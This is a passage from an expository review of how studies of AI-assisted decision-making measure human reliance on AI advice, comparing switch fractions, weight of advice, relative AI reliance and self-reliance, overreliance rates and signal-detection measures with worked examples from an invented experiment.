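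Zhang and colleagues recruited only nine new people for their second experiment. These participants saw the AI's prediction with a bar chart of Shapley values showing how far each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. The researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen the AI's confidence.

The type of information affected switching, F(2, 24) = 4.17, p = .028, but had no significant effect on agreement, F(2, 24) = 0.637, p = .537. In follow-up comparisons, people who saw the AI's confidence switched more than people who saw explanations or only the prediction. Those last two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = .66). Final accuracy was slightly lower with explanations, but did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .457).

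This is weak evidence about explanations. With nine people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that explanations had no effect on behaviour. The researchers also recruited the explanation group separately instead of assigning all 27 people to groups at random. The follow-up tests look too favourable as well. They gave p-values of .011 and below .001 for the two differences involving the confidence group, but with one score per person and an overall p-value of .028, this kind of test could not have produced a value much below .02. The tests presumably treated each person's scores at different levels of AI confidence as separate observations.

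The difference between the switching and agreement results is easier to explain. In this experiment, when the participant's first answer matched the prediction on the screen, the software recorded it as final without offering a choice. Zhang and colleagues called switching the stricter measure for this reason. At the accuracies they report, a person and the AI would give the same answer in about 57% of trials even if their mistakes were unrelated, and more often if they found the same profiles hard. Any effect on switching would therefore be less than half as large in the agreement figures. People also differ in how often their first answers match the AI's, which adds noise to agreement and makes the smaller effect harder to detect. Showing confidence increased switching most when the AI was very confident, which was also when people's first answers rarely differed from the AI's.

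The two fractions can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose one group's first answers match the AI's 80% of the time and the group switches in 20% of disagreements. Its agreement fraction is 0.84. A second group's first answers match the AI's 60% of the time, and it switches in half of its disagreements. Its agreement fraction is only 0.80, although it takes the AI's advice far more often when they disagree.

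Something similar happened to 71 of Yin and colleagues' participants, who were eligible for the bonus, had read that the model was 60% accurate, and had themselves scored between 60% and 80% on the first 20 dates. After they saw the feedback screen, their switch fraction rose by 0.11 (p = .006), but their agreement fraction rose by only 0.005 (p = .721). Their first answers had probably matched the model's less often in the second half. Yin and colleagues had selected them for doing well in the first half, when good answers tended to match the model's, and some of that success would have been luck.

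The switch fraction is usually a better measure than the agreement fraction of whether advice changed anyone's mind, but it uses fewer decisions. Someone whose first answer matches the AI's in 36 of 40 trials has a switch fraction based on four decisions, and someone whose first answer always matches has no switch fraction.

### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, weight of advice is the counterpart of the switch fraction. Yaniv used this measure for historical dates. If someone values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a model's estimate of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, they have moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. When the answer is yes or no, the weight is 1 if the person switches and 0 if they stay, so the average weight over all disagreements is the switch fraction.

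Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues explain the advantage of this measure in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). A person's final estimate can be close to the model's because they revised it a lot or because they had almost the same figure in mind from the start. The distance between the final estimate and the advice is the same in both cases, but the weight is high in the first and low in the second.

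Their formula ignores the direction of movement. In the apartment example, a person who moved away from the advice, to $0.8 million, would also score 0.5. The formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) keeps the sign and would give −0.5. With either version, the ratio becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at $1.39 million and ends at $1.42 million scores 3 for a revision of only $30,000, and a few such scores can distort an average. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined. (The appendix of Raees and Papangelis's review prints the ratio upside down, so it is not a safe place to copy the formula from.)

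*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also shows what a weight implies about the person's view of the adviser. If people average the two estimates in proportion to how precise they think each one is, a weight of $w$ means that they treat the advice as

$$r = \frac{w}{1 - w}$$

times as precise as their own estimate. Yaniv's students, with an average weight of about 0.27, behaved as if the advice were 0.37 times as precise as their own guesses. The calculation makes sense only for weights from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

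People give more weight to advisers who are described as competent, much as Yin and colleagues found with stated accuracy. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

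The average weight people give to advice also depends on whether the researcher includes those who don't revise their answers. In a pension experiment reported in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors chose a portfolio, saw an AI recommendation and could then revise their choice. The average weight was 0.51 among those who revised, but 0.41 when the 77 who changed nothing were included as zeros. Showing some investors a rationale for the recommendation had no significant effect on how far they moved.

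Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise found no significant difference in weight of advice between a transparent model and an opaque one (p = .205). They recruited 1,000 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments. Some saw a model that used two features and displayed its arithmetic, while others saw one that used eight features and hid its workings.

A pilot for that experiment exposed a problem that also applies to the switch fraction. People gave a first estimate for each apartment, saw the model's estimate, and revised their own before moving on to the next apartment. Those with the transparent model began to give first estimates closer to the model's before seeing its estimate, probably because they had learned its rule of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected first estimates for all twelve apartments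 before introducing the model.

In an experiment on hotel reviews, highlighted words could teach people which words influence the AI's answers. Their later first answers would then match the AI's more often, so the group with explanations would have fewer disagreements, and perhaps different kinds of disagreement, than the group without. A difference between the groups' switch fractions could reflect these differences in disagreements as well as people's readiness to take advice. Collecting every first answer before showing any advice prevents this, but researchers then can't see what people learn along the way.

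### Following is not the same as trusting

Both Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues presented these fractions as measures of trust. Yin and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust from 1 to 10, and the ratings followed much the same pattern as the behaviour. Yin and colleagues still acknowledged that trust is hard to isolate, and that surprise or confusion at the gap between the stated and observed accuracy might have influenced participants' behaviour.

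Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, warn against treating either fraction as a measure of trust. They gave 112 people a version of the income task with the threshold raised to $100,000. After each final answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had relied on the model and how far they trusted its prediction. Reliance ratings were 33% higher in trials where people switched to the model's answer than in other trials, but trust ratings were only 5.5% higher. When people were sure of their own answers, they reported relying on the model less and trusting it more, perhaps because its answer often matched theirs.

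The study also has direct evidence that agreement can be a coincidence. In 29% of the trials where the person and the model agreed, the person rated their reliance below 3 out of 7. People may not know exactly what influenced them, so this figure is rough, but it supports Papantonis and Belle's view that switching is the stronger sign of reliance.

### How researchers use the fractions now

Both measures remain common. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, eight reported the agreement fraction, eight the switch fraction and five accuracy after initial disagreement. The share of all studies that use either fraction is probably higher, because the review left out those that measured only agreement or switching. It excluded them because neither fraction reflects whether the advice was right.

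*More Isn't Always Better* used both fractions to study advice from a panel of AI systems. In one task, when the panel was unanimous, people's final answers agreed with it 99% of the time, and they switched to its answer in 88% of disagreements. In one of the conditions with a divided panel, those figures fell to 53% and 30%. The fractions are useful here because the experiment was partly about pressure to conform. However, decisions did not necessarily become more accurate when people followed the majority less, so lower fractions would not have been good evidence of better judgement.

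*Beyond AI advice* instead calculates the switch rate separately for right and wrong advice. It also estimates these rates for experiments that never recorded a first answer, by using a control group that worked without AI. If 40% of the control group disagrees with the AI about a review, but only 20% of the people who saw the advice do, the advice halved the disagreement, so the estimated acceptance rate is 50%. Random differences between the two groups can produce impossible values, below 0 or above 1, which the paper sets to zero. The method makes older data usable, but it can't identify which people changed their minds.

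## Computing relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The switch fraction counts switches to correct and incorrect advice together. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) separate them by splitting the disagreements according to whether the person or the AI was right.

### The four outcomes that count

Schemmer and colleagues use four of the eight possible outcomes of a trial, those in which the first answer and the advice differ. If the person's first answer was wrong, they can follow the right advice (011) or reject it (010). If their first answer was right, they can reject the wrong advice (101) or follow it (100).

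In the other four outcomes, the advice confirms the person's first answer. Schemmer and colleagues leave out 111 and 000 because we can't tell whether someone who keeps a shared answer is relying on the AI. They leave out 110 and 001 because the person has gone against both the AI and their own first judgement, so it is doubtful that this counts as reliance. They would call 001, where both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer, collaboration, which improves accuracy but is outside what they set out to measure.

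Counting right answers lost to wrong advice is an older idea than RSR. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which is about AI in pathology, traces it to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues. They proposed measuring automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, by counting "negative consultations", in which a wrong output overrides a person's accurate judgement. These are the 100s, which RSR relates to the number of chances people had to make that mistake. RAIR does the same for good advice.

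### The two ratios in the invented experiment

With $N_{011}$ for the number of decisions coded 011, and so on, the definitions are:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{N_{011}}{N_{011} + N_{010}} \qquad\qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{N_{101}}{N_{101} + N_{100}}$$

In the invented experiment, RAIR rises from 20/50 = 0.40 without explanations to 32/50 = 0.64 with them, while RSR falls from 24/30 = 0.80 to 18/30 = 0.60.

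Schemmer and colleagues write the denominator of RAIR as a sum of *CA*, for "correct AI advice". This can mislead anyone who copies the formula, because the sum includes only correct advice given to people who were wrong at first. Dividing by all 140 pieces of correct advice would give 20/140, or 0.14, instead of 0.40. Raees and Papangelis list that ratio as a separate measure, the "AI-effect on accuracy". It is the share of the AI's correct advice that led to a correction, but 90 of the 140 pieces went to people who were already right.

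The number of switches combines the two ratios:

$$\text{switches} = 50 \times \text{RAIR} + 30 \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

Without explanations, there were 20 switches to right advice and 6 to wrong advice, or 26 in total. With explanations, there were 32 and 12, or 44 in total. Explanations added 18 switches, 12 to right advice and 6 to wrong advice. The switch fraction, which rose from 0.325 to 0.55, doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

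The switch fraction also depends on how many of each kind of disagreement the experimenter includes. Suppose the experiment without explanations had 60 decisions in which only the person was right, instead of 30, and people switched at the same rates as before. They would switch in 20 + 12 = 32 of 110 disagreements, and the switch fraction would fall from 0.325 to 0.29. RAIR and RSR would stay at 0.40 and 0.80. This stability is an advantage because most experiments in the field include more AI mistakes than users would normally see.

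The ratios are less suited to comparing people of different skill. RAIR includes only cases that the person got wrong at first. For an expert these are mostly hard cases, while for a novice they include many easy ones, where right advice may be obviously right once seen. A novice can therefore have a higher RAIR than an expert without being better at judging advice. Comparing the two groups on the same cases only partly solves this problem, because each person still gets a different subset of them wrong at first.

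### The pair and the yes-or-no test

Schemmer and colleagues call the two ratios together the *appropriateness of reliance*, and plot them as a point in a square with RAIR along the bottom and RSR up the side. Someone who always switches scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never switches scores 0 on RAIR and 1 on RSR. The ideal is 1 on both, which Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach, partly because people can't detect an AI's random errors. Readers need both numbers because a gain in one may come with a loss in the other.

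They treat *appropriate reliance* as a separate, yes-or-no property and equate it with complementary performance, in which a person with AI advice outperforms both the AI alone and the person alone. If people always keep their answer when the AI agrees with it, each of these two conditions can be checked by comparing two counts.

To beat the AI alone, people must reject more wrong advice than right advice:

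$$N_{101} > N_{010}, \quad\text{or}\quad 30 \times \text{RSR} > 50 \times (1 - \text{RAIR})$$

To beat their own unaided accuracy, they must follow more right advice than wrong advice:

$$N_{011} > N_{100}, \quad\text{or}\quad 50 \times \text{RAIR} > 30 \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

In the invented experiment, people easily pass the second test in both conditions, by 20 to 6 without explanations and by 32 to 12 with them. They fail the first test in both conditions. Without explanations, they reject 24 pieces of wrong advice and 30 pieces of right advice. With explanations, they reject 18 of each, so they are as accurate as the AI, at 70%.

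Schemmer and colleagues give only the first inequality as their formula for complementary performance. That is enough when the AI is at least as accurate as the person, but not when the person is better. Suppose only the person is right in 50 decisions and only the AI in 30, with RSR at 0.70 and RAIR at 0.30. People reject 35 pieces of wrong advice and 21 of right advice, so they beat the AI. But they also lose 15 right answers and gain only 9, so they would have done better without any advice. Anyone using the test should check both inequalities. (In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues did compare assisted accuracy with people's unaided accuracy, and found no significant gain.)

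The verdict also depends on the task. In the invented experiment, people with a RAIR of 0.64 and an RSR of 0.60 narrowly fail. With 50 disagreements of each kind, the same behaviour would have passed, because people would have rejected 30 pieces of wrong advice and only 18 of right advice. Whether an explanation "achieved appropriate reliance" in this sense therefore depends partly on the cases the experimenter chose. Schemmer and colleagues accept this and say that different levels of the two ratios may be appropriate for different tasks. They add that ethical considerations could set the standard, since people have a duty of oversight in high-stakes decisions. A hospital might, for example, insist on a minimum RSR even where following the AI more often would raise average accuracy.

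### Three or more possible answers

In ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants chose between more than two answers, so the person and the AI could both be wrong and still disagree. For example, a participant shown a photograph of a crow might answer "raven" while the AI answers "grackle". If the participant switches to "grackle", the decision counts towards the switch fraction but towards neither ratio, because RAIR includes only cases where the AI is right and RSR includes only cases where the person was right at first.

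Suppose the invented experiment had offered four answers, and the two wrong answers differed in 12 of the 30 decisions where both were wrong. If people without explanations switched to the AI's answer in 6 of those 12, they would have switched in 32 of 92 disagreements. The switch fraction would be 0.35 instead of 0.325, and accuracy after initial disagreement would drop from 0.55 to 44/92, or 0.48. RAIR and RSR would not change.

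The ratios leave out cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice are different but both wrong, which is reasonable because switching between them doesn't change accuracy. The switch may still matter in practice. A doctor who abandons a mild misdiagnosis for a dangerous one has relied on bad advice, and the patient is worse off. The simplest solution is to report the number of these disagreements, and how many ended in a switch, next to the two ratios.

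When a task has more than two possible answers, a participant who was right at first may respond to wrong advice by switching to a third answer, which is also wrong. This lowers RSR under Schemmer and colleagues' formula, even though the participant did not follow the advice. In such tasks, 1 − RSR is the share of cases in which people lost a right answer, which can be higher than the share in which they followed wrong advice. The two shares are equal when there are only two possible answers.

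According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), the three-digit codes can be worked out from the answers, but not the other way around. Experimenters should therefore save every answer the person and the AI gave, along with the correct answer.

### The older overreliance rate

Before RSR, the usual measure was the share of wrong advice that the final answer matched:

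$$\text{older overreliance rate} = \frac{\text{final answers that match wrong advice}}{\text{all decisions with wrong advice}}$$

The AI gives wrong advice in 60 of the invented decisions. Without explanations, people's final answer matches the wrong advice in 36 of the 60, a rate of 0.60. In 6 of those 36 decisions they switched to the wrong answer, and in the other 30 they had already given it. With explanations, the final answer matches the wrong advice in 42 of 60, a rate of 0.70.

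Someone who never looked at the advice would score 0.50 on this older rate, because their own mistakes match the AI's in 30 of the 60 cases. As noted earlier, *AI Knows Best?* had the same problem when it reported overreliance for people who had no AI to rely on. The shared mistakes also make any effect of explanations look smaller. RSR fell by 0.20, but the older rate rose by only 0.10, because half of the wrong advice went to people who had already made the same mistake.

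Differences in skill also distort the older rate. A more capable group might be right at first in 45 of the 60 cases and switch to the AI's wrong advice in one in five of those cases, just as the original group did. They would make 15 mistakes of their own and 9 from following the AI, for a rate of 24/60, or 0.40. They would look much less overreliant than the original group, whose rate was 0.60, even though both groups have the same RSR.

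The older rate still has two good uses. It needs no first answer, so it works for concurrent trials and for records of ordinary use where somebody later established the truth. It is also the right measure for an organisation that wants to know whether human review catches an AI's mistakes. In the invented experiment without explanations, 60% of the AI's errors get past the reviewer despite a high RSR of 0.80.

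Raees and Papangelis add a third version in their appendix, which divides the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice by the number of all initial disagreements. The same behaviour can therefore be reported as three very different overreliance rates.

| Version of the overreliance rate | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost, out of cases where only the person was right (1 − RSR) | 6/30 = 0.20 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
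| Final matches with wrong advice, out of all wrong advice | 36/60 = 0.60 | 42/60 = 0.70 |
| Right answers lost, out of all initial disagreements | 6/80 = 0.075 | 12/80 = 0.15 |

There is little reason to use the third version, because its denominator includes disagreements in which the AI was right. Nobody could have overrelied in those cases, so adding more of them lowers the rate.

Thirteen of the 22 studies in the review reported some overreliance rate, but only eight reported underreliance. Ten reported RAIR and nine reported RSR. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers tend to neglect underreliance. If a paper reports only overreliance, readers can't tell whether people became more discerning or just more suspicious.

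### Beneficial and harmful influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, count outcomes differently. They start from the influence a system has over a person's judgement, which they call technological dominance, and distinguish a harmful part, automation bias, from a beneficial part, algorithm appreciation. They name every outcome, including the four that Schemmer and colleagues leave out. Raees and Papangelis compare this scheme with the other two views as follows.

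| Code | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
| 110 | underreliance | not counted | detrimental under-reliance |
| 101 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| 100 | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
| 011 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
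| 010 | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| 001 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial under-reliance |
| 000 | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

In the dominance column, "beneficial" means the final answer was right and "detrimental" means it was wrong. "Over-reliance" means only that the person replaced their own answer with the AI's. These names are useful for describing everything that happened in an experiment, but some imply more than the data support. For example, when a person was right, saw the AI agree and kept their answer, the case is classed as "beneficial reliance", though the AI may have contributed nothing.

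*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) treats this approach and the RAIR–RSR pair as complementary ways to compare styles of explanation. To measure dominance, it uses odds ratios that set harmful outcomes against beneficial ones. The main ratio for wrong advice, with $N$ for the total number of decisions, is:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{N_{100}}{N - N_{100}} \times \frac{N - N_{101}}{N_{101}}$$

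In the invented experiment, this ratio rises from 0.23 without explanations to 0.65 with them. A value above 1 means people followed wrong advice more often than they rejected it. A matching ratio for right advice, which later work calls self-anchoring bias, replaces $N_{100}$ with $N_{010}$ and $N_{101}$ with $N_{011}$. It falls from 1.59 to 0.52, so people go from mostly rejecting right advice to mostly following it.

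In 2026, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, argued that these ratios improve on RSR and RAIR. They say that an odds ratio is easier to interpret, and that it can give more precise estimates because it uses all $N$ decisions instead of just the relevant disagreements. The claim about precision doesn't hold up in the invented data. For the condition without explanations, the approximation that Cabitza and colleagues use in *Calibrating Reliance* gives the logarithm of the automation bias ratio a variance of

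$$\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{194} + \tfrac{1}{24} + \tfrac{1}{176} \approx 0.219$$

Applying the same approximation to only the 30 relevant decisions gives 1/6 + 1/24, or about 0.208. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 6 decisions in which people followed wrong advice and the 24 in which they rejected it, and adding 170 other decisions does not reduce it.

Campagner and colleagues also misdescribe two of the measures they compare. They write that the automation bias ratio equals 1 when RSR is 0, but by their formula it equals 1 when RSR is 0.5 and has no finite value when RSR is 0. They dismiss the appropriateness of reliance as a score that can only be 0 or 1, but Schemmer and colleagues define it as a pair of ratios, relative AI reliance and RSR, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1. Only Schemmer and colleagues' separate test for complementary performance has a yes-or-no result.

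### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues propose 14 measures but advise against using all of them in a single study. They define influence as a system's capacity to change a person's mind or their confidence in a decision, and they aim to separate this from agreement that would have occurred anyway.

They applied the measures to more than 15,000 decisions from the studies that Cabitza and colleagues pooled. In these, 12 radiologists read knee scans, 21 medical professionals read electrocardiograms (ECGs), 7 orthopaedists read spinal X-rays and 274 specialists and trainees watched endoscopy videos. (That makes 314 people, although the paper gives a total of 330.)

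The knee scans and X-rays together give the best argument for measuring more than agreement. Final answers matched the AI's 71% of the time for knee scans and 72% for X-rays, but the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94 for knee scans and 0.20 for X-rays, or a RAIR of very roughly 0.13 and 0.8. When correct advice contradicted them, the radiologists reading knee scans mostly ignored it, while the orthopaedists reading X-rays mostly took it. RAIR would have shown this difference just as well, so the result is better evidence for measuring good and bad switches separately than for any particular formula.

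#### One score for appropriate reliance

The most ambitious of the measures combines everything into a single score, which Campagner and colleagues also call appropriate reliance:

$$\frac{N_{011} + N_{101} + N_{001} + N_{111\uparrow} + N_{000\downarrow}}{N}$$

The arrows stand for the confidence rule described earlier, under which a confirmed right answer counts only if confidence rose and a confirmed wrong answer counts only if confidence fell. This uses information that RAIR and RSR leave out, and a single number makes it easy to rank systems.

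However, the confirmed cases can outweigh the rest. Suppose that in the invented experiment without explanations, confidence rises in half of the confirmed cases and falls in the other half, whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The score is (44 + 45 + 15)/200, or 0.52. Now suppose that explanations make people more confident in general, so that confidence rises in 80% of confirmed cases, again whether the shared answer is right or wrong. The score rises to (50 + 72 + 6)/200, or 0.64, even though RSR falls. Most of the increase comes from indiscriminate confidence, which raises the score because people and the AI are both right three times as often as they are both wrong.

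Published values show how much the score depends on the confirmed cases. For the ECG study, Campagner and colleagues report a score of 0.52, while *Calibrating Reliance* gives 0.17 using the same formula. Campagner and colleagues describe no confidence ratings for that study. First answers matched the AI's in about 69% of decisions, and half of that is almost exactly the 0.35 difference between the scores. Presumably one analysis left the confirmed cases out and the other counted half of them as successes. *Calibrating Reliance* suggests corrective measures for scores below 0.20, so whether these doctors need them depends on how the analysis handles the missing data.

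*Appropriate influence* adjusts this score for chance. It is 1 when every decision counts as a success, 0 when the score equals what it would be if people's answers were unrelated to the AI's, and negative when the score is lower than that. Only the ECG study had a positive value, 0.04, and the knee scans had the lowest, −0.59. The adjustment is sensible, but it doesn't fix the problems with the original score.

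#### The influence index

The *influence index* is how much chance-adjusted agreement with the AI rises from the first answer to the final one. If the two possible answers are equally common in the invented experiment, chance-adjusted agreement is about twice the agreement fraction minus 1. It rises from 0.20 to 0.46 without explanations, an index of 0.26, and from 0.20 to 0.64 with them, an index of 0.44.

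The index excludes agreement that existed before the advice, which makes it a fairer measure of persuasion than the agreement fraction. But it is a rescaled switch fraction (here the switch fraction times 0.8) and doesn't depend on whether the advice was right. Campagner and colleagues conclude from values of 0.27 and 0.18 that the X-ray and ECG readers benefited most from the AI. The accuracy figures show gains in both groups, but a high index alone could equally mean that people had switched to wrong answers.

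This group of papers also uses more than one definition of "deference". Campagner and colleagues divide the number of switches to the AI's answer by the total number of decisions and get 0.19 for the X-ray study. *Calibrating Reliance* divides by the number of disagreements and gets 0.44.

#### What the medical studies show about explanations

The evidence is weaker than Campagner and colleagues suggest when they conclude that explanations made doctors in the knee and ECG studies more likely to stick to their own wrong answers. In the knee study, half the scans came with a coloured map of the regions that influenced the AI's answer. The self-anchoring ratio was 4.19 with maps and 3.54 without for general specialists, and 8.66 with maps and 6.40 without for sub-specialists. The confidence intervals overlap widely in both comparisons, so neither difference is significant by the paper's own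 rule.

The gap was larger for novices in the ECG study, at 2.27 with explanations and 0.51 with advice alone. But these participants saw the advice, answered again, then read an explanation and gave a final answer. They changed 25% of their answers in the advice condition and 5% in the explanation condition, so the 5% appears to count only changes made after the explanation. By then, the participants who were easiest to persuade had already switched. A cardiologist had also written the explanations so that 40% were wrong or not fully relevant, which gave participants a good reason to discount them.

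### Errors that the AI confirms

The main objection to RAIR and RSR is that dropping confirmed errors hides the harm from false reassurance. A doctor who misses a fracture on an X-ray may feel uneasy and plan to look again. If the AI also reports no fracture, the doctor may stop there. Neither ratio counts this outcome (000), even though the advice kept the doctor from finding the mistake.

This kind of harm is well known from older automation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people have acted on an automated system's wrong advice and overlooked problems it failed to flag. RSR covers acting on wrong advice, but it covers unflagged problems only when the person had already spotted them.

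The older overreliance rate includes every confirmed error, but most of these errors might have happened without the AI. To find out how many the AI caused, an experimenter needs a control group that gets a second look at each case without advice. The experimenter can then compare how often each group corrects a wrong first answer on cases the AI also gets wrong. Suppose the control group corrects 20% of these errors. People in the invented experiment started with 30 of them and would have corrected 6 on their own, but they corrected none after the AI confirmed their answers. False reassurance would then have led to 6 fewer right answers, as many as people lost by switching to wrong advice when they had no explanations. RSR would be 0.80 with or without this loss from false reassurance.

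People sometimes change their answer even when the AI agrees with it. In the X-ray study, doctors changed their answer in 24% of decisions but moved to the AI's answer in only 19%. Since there were two possible answers, doctors must have dropped an answer that the AI shared in the other 5%, or about four of 84 decisions. Campagner and colleagues found that the less confident doctors tended to abandon right answers in this way, and suggest that they doubted the AI *because* it agreed with them. Four decisions can't establish that, but they do show that the excluded outcomes sometimes occur, even with only two possible answers.

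When there is no control group, confidence ratings are an easier way to look for false reassurance. If confidence rises as much after the AI confirms a wrong answer as after it confirms a right one, the advice is making people surer without helping them notice their mistakes. Greater confidence may not affect what people do, so this is not yet evidence of harm. An experimenter can measure harm more directly by letting participants request another test or a colleague's opinion, and counting how often they do so when the AI has confirmed a wrong answer.

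## Separating better judgement from more frequent switching

In the invented experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) from 0.40 to 0.64 and lowered relative self-reliance (RSR) from 0.80 to 0.60. The explanations may only have made people more willing to switch, or they may also have changed how well people told right advice from wrong. Separating these effects requires knowing what the two ratios would be for someone who switches without judging the advice.

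### Switching at random

Suppose a participant can't tell right advice from wrong and switches to the AI's answer with probability $s$ whenever it disagrees with theirs. They switch in a share $s$ of the cases where only the AI is right, so their RAIR is $s$. They switch equally often when only they are right, so their RSR is $1-s$. The two ratios add up to 1 however often the participant switches. For example, switching 30% of the time gives an RAIR of 0.30 and an RSR of 0.70, and switching 90% of the time gives an RAIR of 0.90 and an RSR of 0.10.

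The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is therefore a simple measure of discrimination:

$$\text{discrimination} = \text{RAIR} + \text{RSR} - 1 = \text{RAIR} - (1 - \text{RSR})$$

When there are only two possible answers, judgement can be measured as the rate of switching to right advice minus the rate of switching to wrong advice. The result is 1 for perfect judgement, 0 for random switching, and negative for someone who follows wrong advice more readily than right advice. In the invented experiment it is 0.20 without explanations and 0.24 with them. With explanations, people switched much more often (the switch fraction rose by 22.5 percentage points) but were only slightly better at choosing when to switch.

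*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested ways to improve people's reliance on language models, divides the two rates instead of subtracting them. A ratio of 1 means random switching. In the invented data, the ratio falls from 0.40/0.20 = 2.0 to 0.64/0.40 = 1.6, even though the difference rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24. The ratio favours people who rarely switch. Someone who takes 2% of right advice and 0.5% of wrong advice scores 4, while someone who takes 90% and 30% scores 3. To choose between these measures, we need to know roughly how the two rates change when a person becomes more willing to switch and nothing else changes.

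### Sensitivity and the threshold for switching

Signal detection theory deals with this problem in hearing tests and other settings. A listener who reports a tone at the slightest hint of one catches nearly all the real tones but also reports many that weren't there. The theory separates how well the listener hears from how readily they say "yes". *Beyond AI advice* applies it to AI advice, following work by Langer and colleagues. A switch to right advice is a hit and a switch to wrong advice is a false alarm, so the hit rate is RAIR and the false-alarm rate is 1 − RSR.

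The model assumes that each piece of conflicting advice strikes the person as more or less convincing, and that they switch when it is convincing enough to pass a threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. If both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, two numbers describe the person's behaviour:

$$d' = z(\text{RAIR}) - z(1-\text{RSR}) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{RAIR}) + z(1-\text{RSR})\right]$$

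Here $z(p)$ is the point on the standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the averages for right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. The threshold, $c$, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive threshold means the person is reluctant to switch, and a negative one means they switch readily.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
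|---|---|---|
| RAIR + RSR − 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| RAIR ÷ (1 − RSR) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0.55 | −0.05 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, while the threshold dropped by 0.60. If sensitivity had stayed at exactly 0.59 and the threshold had fallen just far enough to raise RAIR to 0.64, RSR would have been 0.59, almost the same as the observed RSR of 0.60. Explanations here mostly made people more willing to switch, which lowered RSR.

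If sensitivity had stayed constant, the simple difference would also have risen from 0.20 to 0.23, and the ratio would have fallen to about 1.6. So the difference is a reasonable quick check, but the ratio can make a change in willingness to switch look like a change in judgement.

The assumption of equal spreads may be wrong. People may instead recognise some advice as right or wrong with certainty and guess about the rest. In that case, RAIR + RSR − 1 stays constant as they guess "switch" more often, and the rise from 0.20 to 0.24 would be a small but real improvement. One pair of rates per condition isn't enough to tell which model is right. An experimenter could find out by varying people's willingness to switch, for example by changing the pay for right answers, and seeing which measure stays stable.

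Sensitivity is also infinite when either rate is 0 or 1. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. A participant who received wrong advice twice and rejected it both times would get a false-alarm rate of 0.5/3, or 0.17, instead of 0. With so few cases, the correction has a large effect on the score.

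Real data suggest that people are reluctant to switch and not very good at choosing when to. Across the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements where the AI was right and kept their own right answer in 80% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a discrimination of 0.14, a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a threshold of about 0.63. The paper also analysed 16 conditions with explanations or other added information, and found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or threshold. These conditions varied, and some showed an explanation without the AI's answer.

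### When more switching makes decisions more accurate

Final accuracy can rise even though RSR falls. If people keep every answer that the AI shares, accuracy depends on the two ratios and on the number of cases of each kind:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{both right}} + N_{\text{only AI right}} \times \text{RAIR} + N_{\text{only person right}} \times \text{RSR}}{N}$$

In the invented experiment, this gives (90 + 50 × 0.40 + 30 × 0.80)/200 = 0.67 without explanations and (90 + 50 × 0.64 + 30 × 0.60)/200 = 0.70 with them.

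Now keep the ratios the same but change the cases, so that only the AI is right in 25 and only the person is right in 55. Accuracy without explanations is (90 + 10 + 44)/200 = 0.72, and with explanations it is (90 + 16 + 33)/200 = 0.695. The same change in behaviour now does harm. Explanations raised RAIR by 0.24 and lowered RSR by 0.20, so they improve accuracy only if

$$0.24 \times N_{\text{only AI right}} > 0.20 \times N_{\text{only person right}}$$

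This requires more than five cases where only the AI is right for every six where only the person is right. Adding AI mistakes to a trial can therefore turn a benefit into a harm even if people respond in the same way.

*Beyond AI advice* uses a version of this formula that assumes the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, so it needs only the accuracy of each. For the invented experiment without explanations, it would predict 67.6% instead of 67%. The error is small here, but people and AI systems often find the same cases hard, so the actual counts are better when available.

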